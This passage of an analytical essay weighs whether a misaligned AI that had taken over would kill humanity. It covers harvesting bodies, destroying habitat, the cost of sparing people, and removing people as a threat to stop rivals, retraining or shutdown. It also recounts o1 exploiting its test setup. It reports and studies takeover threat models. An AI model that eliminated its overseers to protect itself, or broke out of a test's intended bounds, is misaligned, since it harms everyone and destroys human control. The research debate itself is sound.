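$E$ is the heat from that last doubling, and $P$ is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The rest of the denominator is the heat a planet of radius $R$ radiates at temperature $T$, where $\epsilon$ measures how well its surface radiates and $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The formula leaves out greenhouse gases, so it gives 8°C for an Earth without the machines, cooler than the real Earth. Freitas assumes the machines release about 100 million joules per kilogram.

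| Average surface temperature | Rise | Shortest last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 4°C | about 20 months |
| 27°C | 19°C | about 4 months |
| 47°C | 39°C | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 100°C | 92°C | 12 days |

Freitas is hopeful because he thinks the heat from a fast swarm would reveal it at once, while a slow swarm would leave people many months to respond with defensive machines. He recommends using satellites to watch the Earth's surface for hot spots.

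The 20-month estimate is probably too long. A kilogram of dry plant matter releases about 20 million joules when it burns, so machines that lived on it couldn't give off 100 million per kilogram. The total heat assumed in the table is about $5 \times 10^{23}$ joules, but Freitas himself calculates that burning the entire living world would release only $10^{23}$ joules. Machines could also run on sunlight, but the formula already accounts for that. With $10^{23}$ joules, the swarm could burn everything in four months for the same 4°C of warming. With the $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ joules that follow from the 2018 census, it would take less than four weeks. The swarm would run out of fuel long before it had turned all the carbon into machines, but the organisms it burned would still die.

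Peter McCluskey replied to the paper and identified another weakness in it. A swarm could kill living things by cutting them into small pieces and leave most of the digestion for later, so it would do the damage before releasing much of the heat.

Other figures make the scenario look harder. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book by Freitas and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, a first-generation machine needs between 4 and 15 billion joules to build a kilogram of copies. It would have to burn at least 190 kilograms of dry plant matter for each kilogram of itself. Turning living matter into copies of that machine would therefore take far more energy than burning the matter would release. An AI would need a much more efficient design, and nobody has yet built a self-copying machine that can consume whatever it finds. Several commenters on Soares's essay doubt that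 anyone could. Bacteria and fungi show that small machines can digest many materials, though they do it slowly and each kind can digest only some of them.

Some of the machines Freitas describes could kill people without using human bodies or other living things as material. One kind would be airborne, run on sunlight and build itself from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. He estimates that enough of them to cover the whole sky could appear within about two days and would weigh about $3.7 \times 10^{11}$ kilograms. That is slightly less than the weight of all human bodies. Another kind would grow on bare rock like lichen and turn the top centimetre of the world's land into machinery in under three years. Both would starve people by taking the light that plants need. So even with this technology, an AI might find it easier to destroy people's habitat than to harvest people.

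### Whether bodies would be worth a separate trip

With ordinary machinery, one body would provide roughly enough energy for a short journey to fetch it. An average body, children included, stores about 600 million joules. Drying it would take about an eighth of that, and a power station would turn about a third of the rest into electricity. That would produce about 50 kilowatt-hours, worth five dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour and enough to drive an electric van about 200 kilometres. If nobody resisted, collecting bodies within a city would yield more energy than it used. Capturing a person who hid or fought back would very quickly cost more than the electricity was worth.

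While the AI's industry is growing, a van that collects bodies has to do more than break even. If the industry doubles every year, a van worth 40,000 dollars has to earn about 40,000 dollars a year, or the AI would do better to use it for something else. At around four dollars of profit per body, that means 10,000 bodies a year. If the industry doubles every month, it means more than 300 a day. In the model's terms, the "cheap lunch" isn't compatible with the AI's other plans, because the van isn't idle. Soares's "harvest both" assumes that the AI has machines to spare.

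The AI would also have easier sources of energy to collect. A square metre of solar panel produces 50 kilowatt-hours in eight weeks and keeps producing after that. Plants can't flee, and those on an average hectare of land hold as much energy as 2,000 human bodies.

Later, the AI may have used up the good sites and have idle machines, and then even a gain of five dollars is worth collecting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model describes this stage better than the early one, because its agent cares only about the final state and is never in a hurry. But by then the AI would already have cleared the forests and built over the farmland, and most people would have starved before it had any reason to use their bodies as raw material.

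The order could be different if a swarm ate all living matter within days, as the machines in Yudkowsky's one-week story might, because it would take people along with the grass. If the harvest took a year, the swarm could strip the fields long before it reached most people, and they would starve first.

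## The view that people die when their surroundings are used up

An AI that never found it worthwhile to collect human bodies could still want the ground that feeds them. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have all made this argument, and it doesn't depend on what a body is worth. It has five premises:

1. People survive only within a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food.
2. Machines can work well outside that range.
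3. Industry that grows large enough pushes conditions out of that range unless somebody works to prevent it.
4. Preventing it costs something, such as slower growth or land left unused.
5. An indifferent optimizer won't pay for anything that brings its goal no closer.

If such a system runs industry on that scale and nobody can stop it, people die.

Bostrom makes the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he writes that people contain useful atoms and also depend on many more resources near them. He imagines an AI that uses molecular factories to cover the whole surface of the Earth within days or weeks with solar panels, nuclear reactors, rocket launchers and supercomputers with cooling towers, leaving people nowhere to live. The AI might also take human brains apart and scan them for information it needs, which would be a use for bodies, though not as raw material.

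The most likely outcome is that an AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process, according to *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Other versions need less exotic technology. The commenter on Soares's essay who worried about rapid industrialization thinks its by-products matter more than a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun to catch much of its light. A great many ordinary factories would be enough to kill people. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described similar scenarios, in which an economy of machines gradually uses up what people need.

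### What machines need and what industry does

Today's machines depend on their surroundings more than this view implies. Many data centres evaporate fresh water to stay cool, chip factories need extremely pure water, and a heat wave that kills people also makes computers harder to cool. An AI that relied on such equipment would have reason to keep rivers clean and the air mild. But it would only have to protect the equipment. Chip factories already filter only the air inside them. Data centres don't need crops, and they would be better off without oxygen, which corrodes metal. These shared needs might protect people by accident for a while, but would protect them less as machines became able to tolerate harsher conditions.

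There is better evidence that industry changes its surroundings by default, because human industry has done so. People burned coal and other fossil fuels for heat and power, and without intending to, they have helped raise the carbon dioxide in the air by about half since 1750 and warm the Earth by well over 1°C. They did this even though they have to live here, and an AI with no stake in the climate would have less reason to hold back. It might waste less, since the sulphur and metals in factory smoke are worth something to an efficient operator. But it would still give off heat, because nearly all the energy that any industry uses ends up as heat.

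Preventing damage can take few resources. Equipment that removes the sulphur from a coal plant's smoke uses one or two percent of the plant's electricity, yet most owners installed it only after governments required it. A completely indifferent system would not use even that small a share of its resources to prevent damage.

### How much one person depends on

The critics' figures count human bodies but leave out nearly everything a body needs. Farmers use about 4.8 billion hectares for crops and grazing, or 0.6 hectares per person. People also take about 500 tonnes of fresh water per person each year from rivers, lakes and wells, mostly to irrigate crops. Each person's share of the atmosphere weighs about 640,000 tonnes, 13 million times as much as the person.

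If an AI put solar panels on half of one person's 0.6 hectares, they would generate about a million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. That is about 20,000 times the electricity it could get from burning the person's body, which it could do only once.

An average hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes of grain, enough calories for about 13 people, so everybody could live, badly, on bread from an eighth of today's farmland. But that eighth would need good soil and enough rain. Flat, sunny land near water and power lines suits both farmers and industry, and an indifferent optimizer wouldn't choose its sites to spare the best fields.

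Nobody can set aside a share of the air in that way, because air mixes. The atmosphere holds plenty of oxygen, about 150,000 tonnes per person, and each person uses only about 300 kilograms a year. But a long-lived gas from factories on one continent reaches all the others within a year or so, so a farming reserve could become too hot to live in even if the AI built nothing on it.

These figures rebut the objection about bodies, but not Tipler and Schmidhuber's point about the whole Earth. The habitat argument holds against that point only if AIs build a lot on Earth before they leave, or keep building here afterwards.

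### Ants and horses

Soares told Clearer Thinking that people would die like ants under skyscrapers. The comparison illustrates indifference well but extinction poorly, because a skyscraper kills only the colonies on its own plot. If Schmidhuber is right about their total weight, ants are thriving after thousands of years of human building.

Ants are small, breed fast and can live in a crack in the pavement. People need far more room, so the same amount of building would hurt them more. But to kill everyone by building alone, an AI would have to cover nearly all the usable land, as in Bostrom's version. Otherwise it would have to change something that reaches everywhere, like the air.

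Another common comparison is with horses after the car. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Cars and tractors didn't injure them, but owners who had no more work for them bred fewer and used the land that had grown their hay and oats for other things. Part of the decline also came from using horses as raw material, since canneries bought unwanted ones and made them into pet food.

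This comparison suits a worry about wages better than one about an indifferent optimizer. Horses owned nothing and ate what their owners chose to give them, so they lost their food when they lost their work. People own land and can grow food on it until something takes the land. The decline in horses also took more than forty years, longer than most horses live, so much of it could have come from fewer births rather than mass starvation. It stopped well short of zero largely because many people like horses, whereas an indifferent optimizer wouldn't keep any people for pleasure.

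### Hunting and habitat loss in the record of other species

Ants and horses both survived. A harder test is to ask whether people endangered or wiped out other species by using the animals or by taking their habitat.

Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, screened 45,162 studies and used 163 of them. Each of the 163 compared at least two of five causes of biodiversity loss: changes in the use of land or sea, direct exploitation (mostly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade), pollution, climate change and invasive species. Scientists study some causes much more than others, and a simple count of papers would have reflected that. The team instead compared the causes in pairs and ranked them by the results. Most of the studies covered only changes since 1970.

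Changes in the use of land and sea came first, exploitation second and pollution third. The gap between the top two could easily be due to chance, but both were clearly ahead of climate change and invasive species. On land, the spread and intensification of farming put land use clearly ahead of exploitation. At sea, exploitation came first and climate change second.

The different order at sea makes sense, because people can't plough the open ocean and mostly want fish from it. On land they often want the ground and have no use for the animals on it. An AI looking for building sites and sunlight would be more like a farmer than a fishing fleet. But the ranking is only a tendency, since nearly 30 percent of the individual comparisons went against it. In Africa and the Americas, exploitation ranked slightly higher than land use.

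Another large count, however, seems to show that overexploitation threatens more species than habitat loss does. Maxwell, Fuller and colleagues (2016), in *Biodiversity*, examined the threats to 8,688 species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists as threatened or near-threatened. Overexploitation affects 72 percent of them, agriculture 62 percent and climate change 19 percent.

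However, overexploitation in this count includes logging, which harms more than 4,000 species that depend on forests. Loggers want the trees and have no interest in the Nicobar shrew or the Bornean wren-babbler, which suffer when the trees are cut down. Hunting, fishing and collecting for the pet trade, where people want the animal itself, affect about 2,700 species, or 31 percent. Farming alone affects twice as many, so when the same data are sorted by what people wanted, habitat loss affects far more species than the taking of animals does. The University of Queensland's *Guns, nets and bulldozers driving species loss* (2016), which announced the research, blurs this distinction by giving one figure of nearly three-quarters for overharvesting and the conversion of habitat to farmland together.

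The two causes also reinforce each other. More than 80 percent of the species in the count face more than one major threat. *Circling the drain* describes rainforest in Veracruz, Mexico, where clearing the trees shrinks the range of large animals and lets poachers reach places they couldn't before.

### Extinctions on islands

Most endangered species still exist, and the ones that have died out followed a different pattern. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) reports that Kristen Saban and John Wiens at the University of Arizona studied 912 species of plants and animals that went extinct in the past 500 years. Most had lived only on islands, where invasive species, such as the rats, pigs and goats that people brought, were the most frequent cause of extinction. On continents, habitat loss was the most important cause.

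In other counts too, most extinctions were on islands. According to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, islands make up 6.7 percent of the world's land but account for about 70 percent of documented extinctions since 1500. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* reports that 76 percent of 102 extinct genera (groups of closely related species) were from islands. By comparison, only about a fifth of species live solely on islands.

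Rats that sailors let ashore killed island birds, though the sailors wanted neither the birds nor their nesting grounds. People could likewise die from a by-product of an AI's activity, such as waste heat or machines that had escaped its control. The island birds had nowhere else to go, whereas a mainland species often survives in another part of its range. People live on every continent, so an AI that took land bit by bit would be unlikely to kill them all. But they all share one atmosphere, and if it became deadly, they would have nowhere else to go either.

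### The large animals of the Ice Age

Much further back, hunting seems to have caused most extinctions of large land animals. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, review these losses over the past 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived. The losses were worst where modern humans were the first humans to arrive, as in Australia and the Americas, and milder in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their relatives for much longer.

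The review argues against climate as the main cause, because these animals or their ancestors had already lived through ice ages at least as severe. It also rejects the idea that people caused the extinctions by altering habitats, because that explains neither the timing nor why small animals mostly survived. Hunting does explain why the losses were mainly among large animals. They breed slowly, so even a modest number of kills each year can exceed the number of births. The killing didn't have to be quick, and in South America the sites where people butchered large animals span about 10,000 years.

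Some species died out without being hunted, because the hunted ones had gone. Large scavenging birds in the Americas, dung beetles and a big vampire bat had all lived off the large mammals, and they disappeared too.

Not everyone accepts that hunters were responsible. *Destructive by nature?* points out that archaeological sites with the remains of these animals are rare, and that two recent modelling studies disagree about whether climate or humans caused the extinctions. Lemoine, the lead author of the study that found humans responsible, also worked on Svenning's review. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* describes a long debate over the roles of climate and people. Hunting is the better explanation overall, because so many large animals survived earlier ice ages. The case is weaker for Australia, which lost nearly all its large animals, because nobody has yet found a kill site there.

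### Animals that nobody wanted

Hunting is prominent in this record because people eat meat. Few expect an AI to want human bodies in the same way, so the mammoth is a poor guide to what would happen to people. The Nicobar shrew is a better guide, because the loggers who endanger it have no use for it. The usual danger to species that nobody wants to use is habitat loss. This supports the view that an indifferent AI would be more likely to kill people by destroying their habitat than by using their bodies as raw material.

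But the record is much stronger evidence that habitat loss endangers species than that it wipes them out. Saban and Wiens drew on data for almost two million species, of which 912, or about one in 2,200, had died out. The true number must be higher, since nobody monitors most species closely. Still, species often survive the loss of most of their habitat, and a great many have survived on the land left after people turned more than a third of the world's total into fields and pasture.

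An indifferent optimizer might leave less habitat than people do. Human demand for farmland slows once people have enough to eat, while a goal like making more paperclips has no such limit. People also protect other species, which an indifferent optimizer would have no reason to do. Stolte reports that Wiens partly credits conservation for the fall in extinction rates in several groups of species over the past century. Svenning and colleagues note that Europe's bison have multiplied more than 160-fold since the early 1960s, during a period when Europeans became more tolerant of large wild animals.

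Like mammoths, people couldn't replace heavy losses quickly, because they breed about as slowly as elephants. They also count as megafauna, which scientists who study extinct animals usually define as species weighing at least 45 kilograms. But people can move to another country, build greenhouses and sabotage logging roads. No other species is known to have understood what was happening to its habitat and been able to make itself a new one.

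### Whether people could survive in shelters

People might therefore survive in sealed shelters after the land and air outside could no longer support them. Nuclear submarines already make their own oxygen and fresh water from seawater, and can stay under for months until food runs low. A few thousand people with a reactor, indoor farms and a large store of spare parts might outlast any temporary disaster.

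*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that the destruction caused by an AI takeover might not end. A nuclear explosion has a blast radius and antibodies limit a pandemic, but a growing machine civilization would keep expanding until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. On this view, a shelter would only delay the deaths of the people in it.

People living in a shelter need less from outside, but they still need electricity and equipment. Growing one person's food under lamps takes very roughly 10 kilowatts of electricity, because lamps and plants both waste most of the energy they receive. A shelter for 1,000 people would therefore need 10 megawatts, about the average output of 26 hectares of solar panels, instead of 600 hectares of farmland. It would also need to replace lamps, pumps and electronics as they wore out, and the factories that made them would no longer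 be supplying people.

Living in a sealed habitat is difficult even with help nearby. In 1991 eight people shut themselves into Biosphere 2, a greenhouse complex of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona. After sixteen months the oxygen had fallen so low that the operators pumped in more from outside. A shelter with a reactor could make oxygen by splitting water, as submarines do, but it would still have to get rid of its heat. A hundred metres of rock would keep a hot surface from warming the shelter for about 300 years. It would also trap the heat from the lamps, so the occupants would have to pump that heat to the surface, which takes more power the hotter the surface is.

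How long people in shelters survived would depend on what the machines did next. If the machines moved into space or stopped growing, a well-built shelter might last for generations. If the machines kept mining the Earth, they would eventually dig up the rock around the shelter, without ever having looked for the people inside.

Shelters on this scale might prevent extinction, but nearly everyone would still die. Growing food under lamps for all eight billion people would take about 80 trillion watts, four times the world's current total energy use.

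## The view that sparing people is cheap enough to happen

An industry that already used as much energy as the world does now would need to double fewer than three times to add enough energy to grow everyone's food under lamps. If the industry kept growing, the lamps would soon take only a tiny share of its output. Some researchers who think AI is very dangerous still expect that an AI would probably give up that small a share to keep people alive.

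One of them is Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback. He is the commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* who worried more about industrial by-products than about a Dyson swarm. In that 2023 comment, he accepts most of the habitat argument and agrees that an AI that developed as fast as it could would wreck the places people live and kill a lot of them. But he guesses that an AI would give up only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by keeping people alive. If he is right, an AI with even a very slight wish for people to survive would spare them.

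Carl Shulman, another longtime researcher on AI risk, replied that he agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, later expressed the same view as a set of probabilities in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025).

### Why delay costs more than the Earth itself

The Earth's matter is worth almost nothing to an AI that can spread across the universe. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that something leaving here now at close to the speed of light could reach between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. The Earth has about six millionths of the mass of an average star.

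Time is worth much more, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord puts the present limit at 16.5 billion light years, even for light, and it shrinks by about one light year every year (measured on a grid that stretches along with space). Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the reachable universe that an AI loses by waiting a year is

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3\,\Delta r}{r} = \frac{3}{16.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10}$$

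This is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year out of 20 billion. The proportion is similar for slower spacecraft, down to about 2 percent of the speed of light.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Stars lost, by the low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 2 trillion | 500 million |
| 1 month | 1 in 66 billion | 15 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 180 billion |
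| 5.5 years | 1 in a billion | 1 trillion |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,500 | 180,000 trillion |

If keeping the Earth livable slowed an AI by a month, the AI would lose 15 billion stars. Those stars have more than a thousand trillion times the mass of the Earth, so nearly all of what it would lose by sparing people comes from the delay rather than from giving up the planet for good. The 15 billion stars are still only one part in 66 billion of what the AI could have had, which is near the middle of Christiano's range.

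Soares expects an AI to hurry because delay would lose it galaxies, but Christiano and Greenblatt look at the proportion lost. Ord, writing about a human civilization, thinks the proportion is what matters for most purposes. He points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. An AI might spend more than a month perfecting its probes anyway, and if the probes weren't ready, a month of slower industry might not delay the launch.

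The figure of a month is a guess, which neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives from a model of industry. Christiano thought the slowdown would be "more like a month than a year", or only hours or days if AI progress is as fast as MIRI's researchers expect. Greenblatt thinks it is probably under a month and very likely under a year.

The argument would still hold if the delay were sixty times longer than estimated, because an AI delayed by less than five and a half years loses less than a billionth. Suppose an AI whose industry doubles every year builds only an eighth of what it could have built on Earth before it moves into space. It needs three more doublings to catch up, which take three years. Or suppose it has thirty doublings to go and its precautions stretch each one from twelve months to fourteen. That delays it by five years, so it loses just under a billionth.

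Ord's figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as in the standard cosmological model, but he warns that this is not settled. If the acceleration doesn't continue, an AI would probably lose even less by waiting.

### What a slightly concerned AI might save

Greenblatt ranks several ways an AI could keep people alive by how much of its resources each would take. The most demanding is to preserve the Earth by holding industry below the level that would do catastrophic environmental damage. He thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Boiling the oceans, destroying the living world and keeping people in shelters would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer simulations, or uploads, would take less still, and he thinks it might use a trillionth or less. A trillionth is equivalent to a delay of about two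 days.

Whether an upload counts as survival is a matter of opinion. Greenblatt counts it as survival if the person consents, or would consent after thinking it over, and as death otherwise. Soares suspects most people would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and left only a recording of their brains.

An AI with only a slight concern for people might well choose one of the options that take fewer resources. It could then destroy the whole human habitat without killing everyone. People in its shelters would be better off than people in shelters they had built themselves, because the AI could supply electricity and spare parts and would avoid digging up the rock around them.

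An AI would give up less by not using human bodies as raw material than by doing any of this, since their energy would put it ahead by three days at most, and by much less once its industry had grown. But everyone would still die unless the AI also gave up the resources needed to preserve their habitat or provide a substitute.

### How Greenblatt estimates the death toll

Greenblatt's estimates are for a world in which AIs that have gone badly against their developers' intentions have already seized effectively all power. In that case, he expects about 50 percent of people to die, averaged over outcomes that range from almost nobody dying to everybody dying. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent, defining extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years because of the takeover.

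Industrial expansion is the largest part of the extinction estimate. He builds that part up as follows:

1. There is perhaps an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it.
2. There is about a 20 percent chance that a slight reason isn't enough. Multiplying 85 percent by the remaining 80 percent gives about a 70 percent chance that people are spared.
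3. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs care a lot more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people. This would often overcome the obstacles in the second step, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15.
4. The AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which improves people's chances a little more.

That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He adds about 4 points to the chance of extinction for AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death, and about 5 more for the takeover itself, because killing people might help the AIs win or keep power. This brings the chance of extinction to roughly 25 percent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die anyway, which adds about 25 points and brings the expected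 death toll to about half of humanity.

These numbers are judgments, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In the discussion under Soares's essay, he first gave a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later lowered that to around 20 percent.

The result depends heavily on the first step, which gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would care even a little. One commenter on the notes accepts the structure of the argument but puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Changing it to 15 percent and leaving the other steps alone raises the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity from about 25 percent to nearly 90 percent.

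Greenblatt doesn't think such disagreements should much change what people do about AI. Even if everyone survived, humans would have lost control of their future. Christiano similarly finds the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent.

### When a low price isn't low enough

A month's delay is a tiny loss only for a patient AI. Suppose an AI cares 5 percent less about results for every year it must wait. A month's delay then loses it 0.4 percent of everything it values, which is almost 300 million times the loss from galaxies it can no longer reach. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over. Much of what they wanted might have lost its value by the time they won, and people could more easily persuade them not to try by offering a quick reward.

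Competition between AIs could make an AI lose even more by sparing people. Suppose two equally strong AIs each have an industry that doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half the size of its rival. If they then divide the universe in proportion to their strength, its share drops from a half to a third. An AI with no rival would lose one part in 66 billion from the same pause. Both AIs could care about people a little and still wreck the Earth, unless they found a way to agree on a slower pace.

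Christiano thinks a conflict of this kind is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, more likely than complete indifference. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If Christiano is right, even AIs that aren't indifferent optimizers could kill people by destroying their habitat.

An AI might also never get around to sparing people. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations are bad at pursuing extremely small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, because somebody has to notice the task, plan it and keep it going. He thinks AIs already managing a huge industrial expansion might do better, and he considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

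Whether an AI with a slight concern for people would spare them also depends on what that concern consists of. The commenter who gave the lower odds describes an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains a thousand points for each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would lose it more points than it could gain from the solar system, but far fewer than it could gain from the whole reachable universe, so the commenter expects it to slow down for people's sake. But a month's delay would lose this AI 15 billion stars, or 15 trillion points, while killing everyone would lose it only 8 billion points. The longest delay it would accept is about 23 minutes. Even keeping people alive as uploads on a trillionth of its resources would lose it far more points than killing them.

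To accept a month's delay, the AI would have to value each person about as much as two stars, which sounds like a lot of concern. An AI for which humanity's survival makes up a billionth of the total value it could ever achieve would gain 66 times as much by sparing people as it would lose from the delay. A billionth sounds like slight concern, but by the low estimate it is worth 125 stars per person. Christiano and Greenblatt mostly think of concern as a share of an AI's resources, and on that view the small loss from sparing people is decisive. If an AI's concern is instead a fixed amount for each person, it could be real and still be too weak to save anyone.

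### Stones, anthills and a billionaire

The main reply to all this is that an AI would need a reason to spare people, even if doing so took very little of its resources. In the 2024 essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky compares an AI with Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors but left a gap so that sunlight could reach the Earth, it would give up about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the energy it could collect. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77, and he will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

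The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a similar answer in "To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?" Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would take almost no effort, but you have probably never done it. Hardly anyone puts out sugar for the nearest anthill either. An AI could do countless things that take few resources, and it would need some reason to choose preserving humans. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random until his money ran out, he probably wouldn't fund any particular thing you had in mind.

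The $77 figure is too high, because an AI that could surround the Sun would also have other stars. A commenter in the thread *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* points out that the Earth's share should be smaller by a factor of about $10^{20}$. Arnault's equivalent would then be about a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, although a month's delay would still come to $2.58. The correction doesn't affect Yudkowsky's point, because an AI with no interest in people wouldn't give up $2.58 for them either.

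Other readers objected to the choice of Arnault, who has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so a prediction that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay adds that people would be asking an AI to let them keep what they already have, which most people find easier to grant than a request for a gift. Yudkowsky replies that he did not mean that Arnault does no good. He argues that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie "if he wanted to", and that this condition matters far more than his $170 billion in explaining such a purchase.

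Yudkowsky also considers whether people could pay for their sunlight by trading with the AI. Trade would protect them only if they made better use of the sunlight than the AI could, by the AI's own standards. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs fewer hours than Sylvania to make either hot dogs or buns, but if each specializes a little, Freedonia saves one hour in 26 and Sylvania saves five in 50. Those savings are relative to having no trade, though, and Freedonia might gain more by taking Sylvania's land, as Europeans often did in the Americas.

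Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. His short answer is that if a company's AI ran off to the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another AI. He also gives an example of persistence from a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found another flaw in the test setup, started the server itself and made it print the secret text.

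A commenter offers a counterexample from the board game Hex. The developers of HexHex, a Hex-playing program, trained it only to win. It doesn't finish games quickly once a win is secure, and they had trouble training it to do so. An AI whose goal could be fully achieved might likewise leave resources unused. But Greenblatt points out that if there are several AIs, only some of them need to start a fast expansion for it to happen, unless the others stop them.

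### How likely a slight concern is

The two sides agree about a totally indifferent AI. Greenblatt writes that if AIs had effectively all the power and no reason of any kind to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Soares limits *But why would the AI kill us?* to that case, and Yudkowsky limits his essay similarly.

They disagree about how likely it is that an AI would care, even slightly, whether people live. Christiano argues that very little caring is needed. A trillionth of the world's income, for comparison, is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on the environment, and he thinks most societies would also spend $100 a year to help aliens, to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they don't believe in. He expects AIs' preferences to be as messy as people's, with many small parts, at least one of which could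 easily concern the civilization that built them, since they would have dealt with it constantly. Humans are the only example so far of minds this capable, and they care a little about weaker creatures. He can imagine the chance that an AI would care a little being as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

Soares thinks human kindness depends on many details of how people evolved. In *Niceness is unnatural* he argues that a mind for which all those details were different would probably end up far from anything people would recognize as niceness. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values.

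Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something a bit like humans, but he expects it to satisfy that preference by building an improved imitation. He compares this to people who decide to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. This might please them, but the original animals would be gone. Christiano answers that if somebody is trying to help a creature and finds that it hates the plan, they will usually try another. He doesn't think such ordinary consideration requires a rare or precise kind of mind.

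Greenblatt and Christiano also think an AI might spare people because other civilizations would reward it for doing so, whether it meets those civilizations or only reasons about them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell recordings of people's brains to aliens, but he doesn't count that as leaving people alone, and he suspects that the more exotic versions of the idea are confused.

In 2024 someone who had followed these exchanges still found the matter unresolved and posted the question *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?* One difficulty is that Christiano and Soares were mostly arguing about minds in general, whereas developers train real models on human writing and then reward them for being helpful and considerate. That training probably makes some slight concern for people more likely. Soares gives it little weight, because a system can predict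 what a caring person would say without caring itself. A commenter replied that this objection applies better to a model trained only to predict text than to one also trained to prefer some kinds of answer. But present models work under people who can retrain them or switch them off, so their good behavior is weak evidence of what a much more powerful AI would give up for people who could do neither.

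## The view that people would be removed as a threat or an obstacle

As long as people can retrain an AI or switch it off, an AI whose goals conflict with theirs has a reason to get rid of them. It might kill them on purpose, long before it had any use for their atoms or had ruined the places where they live. This motive also complicates the claim that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people, because the claim accounts for a month's delay but not for the danger people pose to the AI.

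### The threat of a second superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI would have reason to kill people because, having built one superintelligence, they might build a rival to it. The AI could instead make all its factories and computers able to withstand whatever people built next, or watch everybody closely enough to catch any attempt, even as they tried to evade it. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than either, and asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it.

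Neither objection about small shares affects this argument, because people could still build a rival even if their bodies were worthless and the whole Earth were a negligible resource.

Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could guard people using much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Shulman suggests that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and that they could also run the buildings and equipment people lived in. The police would be additional copies of the AIs and robots the society already had everywhere, and he thinks running them would take few resources compared with what human bodies use.

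The share of an AI's energy needed to guard people depends on when it has to guard them. If each guard ran on 100 watts, as a person does, eight billion guards would need 800 billion watts. That is about 4 percent of the energy the world uses now, and it would fall below a trillionth of the AI's energy only when the AI was using 0.2 percent of the Sun's output. After ten doublings of today's industry, though, the share would be only 0.004 percent, which would matter to hardly any AI. But an AI still trying to gain control might not have enough robots for the job, or might not trust them to catch everything. Christiano accepts this, and thinks a weak AI could kill a lot of people during a takeover, either by carrying out threats to make others back down or because it had no other way to be sure they were harmless.

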